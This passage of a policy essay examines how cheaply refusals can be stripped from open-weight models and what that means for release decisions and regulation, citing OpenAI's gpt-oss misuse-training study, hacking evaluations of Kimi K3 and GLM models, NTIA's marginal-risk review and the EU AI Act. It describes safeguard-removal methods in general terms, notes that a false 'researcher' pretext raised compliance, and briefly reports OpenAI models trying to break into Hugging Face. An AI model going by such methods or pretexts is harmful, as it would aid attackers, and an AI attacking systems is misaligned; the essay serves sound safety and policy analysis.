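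The subject itself is probably the bigger obstacle. Security knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Defending a network requires understanding much the same flaws as attacking it, so a filter strict enough to hinder attackers would also hinder defenders. Hacking also draws heavily on general skill. When Wallace and colleagues looked at why gpt-oss failed at hacking challenges, they mostly found poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon, with comparatively few gaps in security knowledge. A model that gets better at long programming tasks will improve on those points even if its developer deletes every document about hacking from the training data. For this reason, Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question, but they consider filtering out whole fields of science more promising.

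In biology, too, the keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues used inevitably caught ordinary documents that mentioned pathogens, and standard tests might not detect what the model lost by not training on them.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

If defences only make tampering harder, a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know what the model can do without those defences. Developers were slow to consider this. Lermen and colleagues, who removed the refusals from Llama 2 in 2023, noted that Meta's paper on the model did not discuss hostile fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues make a related criticism of the 2024 reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, which estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe requests. Those rates measure the models' behaviour as released, not after an attacker has modified them.

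OpenAI assumed that the safeguards on gpt-oss would fail. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, using expert material and a web browser for biology, and 264 practice challenges and a computer terminal for hacking.

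A test of the released model can be misleading. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the misuse training, it scored above the researchers' baseline for human experts, though it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on every biology test but one, where it led by one point. In external tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two scored about the same, and the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. The hacking results barely changed. The model had never refused those tasks, and in simulated networks it achieved nothing unless the researchers gave it hints.

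In its August 2025 gpt-oss study, OpenAI reported removing almost all of the model's refusals. It released the original model anyway. The study is a clear counterexample to a July 2026 statement by the director of the organisation behind the 27-model terrorism test, who wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release with a published attempt to remove its guardrails. His statement is easier to defend if he meant only abliteration, because OpenAI used further training. OpenAI also did not try to measure how much effort removal takes. It assumed that removal would happen and measured the consequences.

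### Deciding whether to publish

OpenAI based its decision on two comparisons. The first was with a fixed threshold, the "High" capability rating in its safety framework. A model reaches "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to the model card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss stayed below "High" in both biology and hacking. The second comparison concerned marginal risk, the risk that releasing the weights adds to what closed models and existing technology already pose. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

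If anything, the second comparison overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to the rival open models. Wallace and colleagues gave those models no misuse training, so an attacker could probably have got more out of them than their scores suggest. But they acknowledge that their training data was limited, that better tools might have raised gpt-oss's scores, and that they did not try to train it on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

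Later releases give another reason for caution about the hacking result. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's coding and agentic gains solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and in the company's own tests GLM-5.3 outscored every other model at detecting exploitable flaws. Additional training also produced K3.1 Pro's jump from 33.3%. Both companies surely spent more and had more expertise than most attackers could. But their results show that a determined and wealthy group can make a model more capable than it was at release, and how much a test like OpenAI's reveals about that risk depends on the effort put into the test.

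Moonshot's stated aim for K3.1 Pro resembles the marginal-risk comparison. The company told AsiaOne that it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cuts. The 9.5-point reduction was enough to meet Moonshot's aim because the released version did not beat DeepSeek's model, though it was still very capable at hacking.

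Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this reasoning. If each developer checks only that its model adds little to what is already available, small increases can together take open models past a dangerous level without any single release appearing to be at fault. One careless release also raises the baseline for other developers' models. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well. In 2025 gpt-oss could pass both tests, but they warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach "High" and safe releases would probably need new methods.

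Refusals offer little reassurance in the meantime. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3's limited ability reduced the danger, but K3.1 Pro improved on that ability within about three months.

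Developers can also delay releasing the weights. Z.ai held back those of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and scheduled the weights for 4 November at the latest. Casper and colleagues favour staged releases because a developer can watch how people use the model and still change its plans. Twelve days leaves little time to learn from that use, however, and customers of a hosted service cannot edit the weights. To learn how the model behaves after such editing, the developer has to try it before releasing the weights.

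## What does removability imply for government policy on open weights?

Removing a model's refusals is cheap, and no published defence reliably prevents it. One argument about release policy starts from that fact:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its refusals, often for a few dollars.
2. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and the developer cannot see or stop what people do with copies on their own machines.
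3. Anyone deciding on a release should therefore assess the model as if it never refused.

The removability of refusals determines only which version of a model to assess, namely the one without them. Safeguards that survive their removal, such as filtered training data, still count in the model's favour. Removability is also no reason to withhold a model that can do nothing dangerous even without refusals.

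To justify withholding weights, the argument needs a further premise: the unrestricted model would add serious marginal risk, and the benefits of openness would not outweigh it. Roughly, withholding makes sense when

harm with the release − harm without it > benefits of the release

Because safeguards can be removed, the harm with the release has to be estimated for a model that never refuses. The harm without the release depends on what people can already do with closed models, other open models and a search engine. People who agree about abliteration can therefore still disagree about open weights if they estimate that second harm differently.

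### How the US government treated the argument in 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a review of open weights that President Biden had ordered. The review, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, draws on 332 public comments and accepts all of the argument except the further premise.

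NTIA assumed that people with access to the weights could remove safeguards, and it cited BadLlama, the attack on Llama 2 that cost less than $200. None of the report's 286 endnotes cites the refusal-direction study, which Arditi and colleagues had published about six weeks earlier, but the omission hardly matters because NTIA already considered removal cheap.

NTIA also acknowledged that release is irreversible. A platform can take a model down, but people who have downloaded it can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

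The official definition of a "dual-use foundation model" already covered large models that posed a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to pose one, even if the developer had added safeguards against dangerous use.

The disagreement therefore came down to marginal risk. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed models.
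- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from open models that are already available.

NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the ability to restrict a model's weights if the model crossed a threshold.

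An appendix illustrates the method with a model that helps someone make a weapon. The example combines two indicators: how much training the person still needs, and how hard the materials are to get. If the task still requires a doctorate and materials from heavily regulated suppliers, the government does nothing. If a master's degree and a lightly regulated supplier are enough, the government considers restricting either the models or the materials.

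NTIA favoured openness in the meantime for several reasons. Open weights let universities, nonprofits and small companies work with models they could not afford to train. Hospitals and banks can use them without sending confidential data to a developer. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter adds that outside auditors need access to the weights for most useful tests, so openness helps expose a developer's mistakes. A ban would also have prevented much of the research that could show whether one was needed.

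### Problems with marginal risk

Most of the organisations that commented on marginal risk, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, supported it as a standard. The standard prevents a government from banning an open model for giving information that anyone can find in a library. But it has weaknesses, some of which NTIA itself pointed out.

Comparing each model with those already available lets risk build up in small steps, as OpenAI's researchers warned in their gpt-oss study. NTIA wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. But its own conditions make that principle hard to enforce, because a model no more dangerous than its predecessors adds no marginal risk. The comparison with smaller models has a similar problem, because the baseline rises as small models improve. NTIA noted that Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number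 of tests.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. NTIA proposed watching closed models for early warning. It called the time between a capability's appearance in the leading closed models and its appearance in open ones the "policymaking runway". Commenters in 2024 estimated this at about six months to a year and a half. A government that waits for proof of harm from open models will have used up that time before it acts.

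### Do unrestricted models now add serious risk?

In 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the pilot test of 27 models described earlier, has evidence that this is no longer true. Its researchers compared the models' answers with what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. Fifteen of the 27 gave at least one answer about such weapons or explosives that went beyond this baseline. Nine gave answers that the researchers judged accurate and detailed enough to act on.

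Only four of the 27 models were closed and two were altered, so at least nine of the fifteen were open-weight models with their original safeguards. Those models' refusals were already failing before anyone tried to remove them. The two altered models complied with nearly every request, but that doesn't show their answers were useful, since a model can agree to a request and answer it badly.

The pilot is weaker evidence of marginal risk than the count of fifteen suggests. The researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers, or about 90 per model, and a single answer was enough to put a model over the threshold. They tested 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on their list. The baseline also covers only public information, so the pilot does not show how much more an attacker gets from an open model than from a closed one, or from a new open model than from an old one.

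The evidence on hacking is more direct, and comes mainly from the July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. K3's safeguards did not hinder the tests, so the testers saw roughly what an attacker would get. CAISI (2026) reports that in one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models, so it added something to what open models could already do.

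The strongest closed models did much better, completing the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 real software flaws, the best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. But the testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have them on, so the gap in ability overstates how much more an ordinary attacker could get from a closed model.

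CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route to the target. The testers did not compare K3 with an attacker using ordinary hacking tools, many of which are free. The results show that open models have become more capable, but we can't tell from them how much harm will follow.

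The lag between closed and open models in hacking ability has also become shorter. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open models of early and mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks but only a nearly seven-month-old one on simulated networks. AISI cautioned that open models might not keep pace with the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. If they do, defenders will have only months to prepare for open models that have the same abilities but lack the same safeguards.

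This evidence makes the further premise much more plausible for the most capable models than it was in 2024, especially in hacking. It does not support the premise for open models in general, most of which are far less capable.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

Closed models fail too. The two safest models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from the United Arab Emirates. Across all the models, compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user made the same technical request but claimed to be a researcher. If a false excuse works on a closed model, withholding open weights prevents less harm. Closed models still have an advantage over time because their providers can keep fixing weaknesses after release.

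Lack of information is also only one barrier to harm. NTIA pointed out that someone who knows how to make a biological or chemical weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. This is a good reason to doubt that a more informative chatbot leads directly to more attacks, and it means that controls on materials can reduce the danger whatever happens to the models. The argument is weaker for hacking, where the model can carry out much of the attack itself and the attacker needs little beyond a computer and a target.

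Open models also benefit defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and the company used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Researchers also need open weights to study safeguards. Arditi and colleagues used them to find the refusal direction, and anyone testing a defence against its removal needs them too. These benefits are substantial, but they don't all require the newest model to be public on its first day. A developer could give security teams and researchers early access while it tests the weights.

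The hardest objection for any single government to answer is that its rules apply only within its borders. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter warns that if other countries capable of building open-weight models do not restrict them, the risks will persist regardless of US policy, while talent and investment may move abroad. The two open models that led in hacking in mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and then K3, both came from Chinese companies. A US ban on publishing weights would not have stopped either release, and it could have left defenders more dependent on foreign models.

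The First Amendment may also limit what the US government can do. Some commenters told NTIA that it protects publishing weights, as some courts have held for software code, though other legal scholars disagree. NTIA thought a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evading human control, would face fewer challenges than one based on what it expresses.

### Current rules and proposals

US policy now depends on voluntary review. On June 2, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers can then give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release.

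An open-weight model could qualify for review because the threshold depends on hacking ability. But its developer can decline the review, and the government cannot use the order to block a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order explicitly gives no authority to require licences or permits for developing or distributing models.

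An early review is the last chance to catch a problem in an open model before its release becomes permanent, while a closed model allows other chances. Making the review voluntary therefore leaves a larger gap for open models. The K3 evaluation shows that governments can use the time before the weights come out. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI published the results on July 23. The results gave defenders a warning, but the order gave US agencies no power to delay the release of the weights.

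A government could also restrict the use of open models rather than their publication. The US could, for example, bar Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support American alternatives. This could reduce the government's dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would do little about abliteration, because someone planning an attack could still use a Chinese model, and refusals are just as easy to remove from an American one.

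The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules. Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, which partly answers the objection about borders.

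Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall achieves little once people have copies of the weights, and according to recital 112 of the EU AI Act, compliance may be harder to secure after an open release. The duties that apply before release therefore matter most. Article 55 does not specifically mention removing refusals, but a developer that tests the model only with its refusals intact can hardly claim to have assessed the risk of publishing it.

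### Removal tests and duties on hosts

Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before an open release and to publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release or no release may be appropriate. He still considers open weights among the most valuable developments in the field.

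Governments would learn little from testing only whether refusals can be removed, because removal almost always works. A more useful test would measure what the model can do afterwards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and how much the removal cost. Governments would also have to define "highly capable". The US threshold for hacking comes from a classified process, so outsiders may be unable to check how it applies to an open model. Hadley also wants terrorism tested as a separate category, because reviews of weapons and hacking leave out much of what terrorist groups do. In the pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about subjects such as operational security.

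Hadley's other main proposal concerns the companies between a published model and its users, such as the platforms that distribute weights and the hosts that run models for customers. He argues that hosts in particular could check customers who run altered models on a large scale. In 2024, NTIA raised the stricter option of requiring platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites.

Such duties would work best for the largest models. As NTIA observed, large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where they are subject to legal demands. Few people could run K3 at home, so an attacker would probably have to rent computing power or pay for a hosted version, and the company providing either one could ask questions or refuse service. An attacker could run a small enough model on a laptop without using either kind of company. Removing that model from the main platforms would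 make it harder to find, but people could still share copies.

Borders also limit what duties on hosts can achieve, since a company in a permissive country could offer an altered model to anyone with an account. A blanket ban on hosting altered models would hurt legitimate users, such as security teams. Requiring hosts to check who their customers are and what they plan to do would burden those users less and restore some of the oversight that disappears when a developer publishes the weights.
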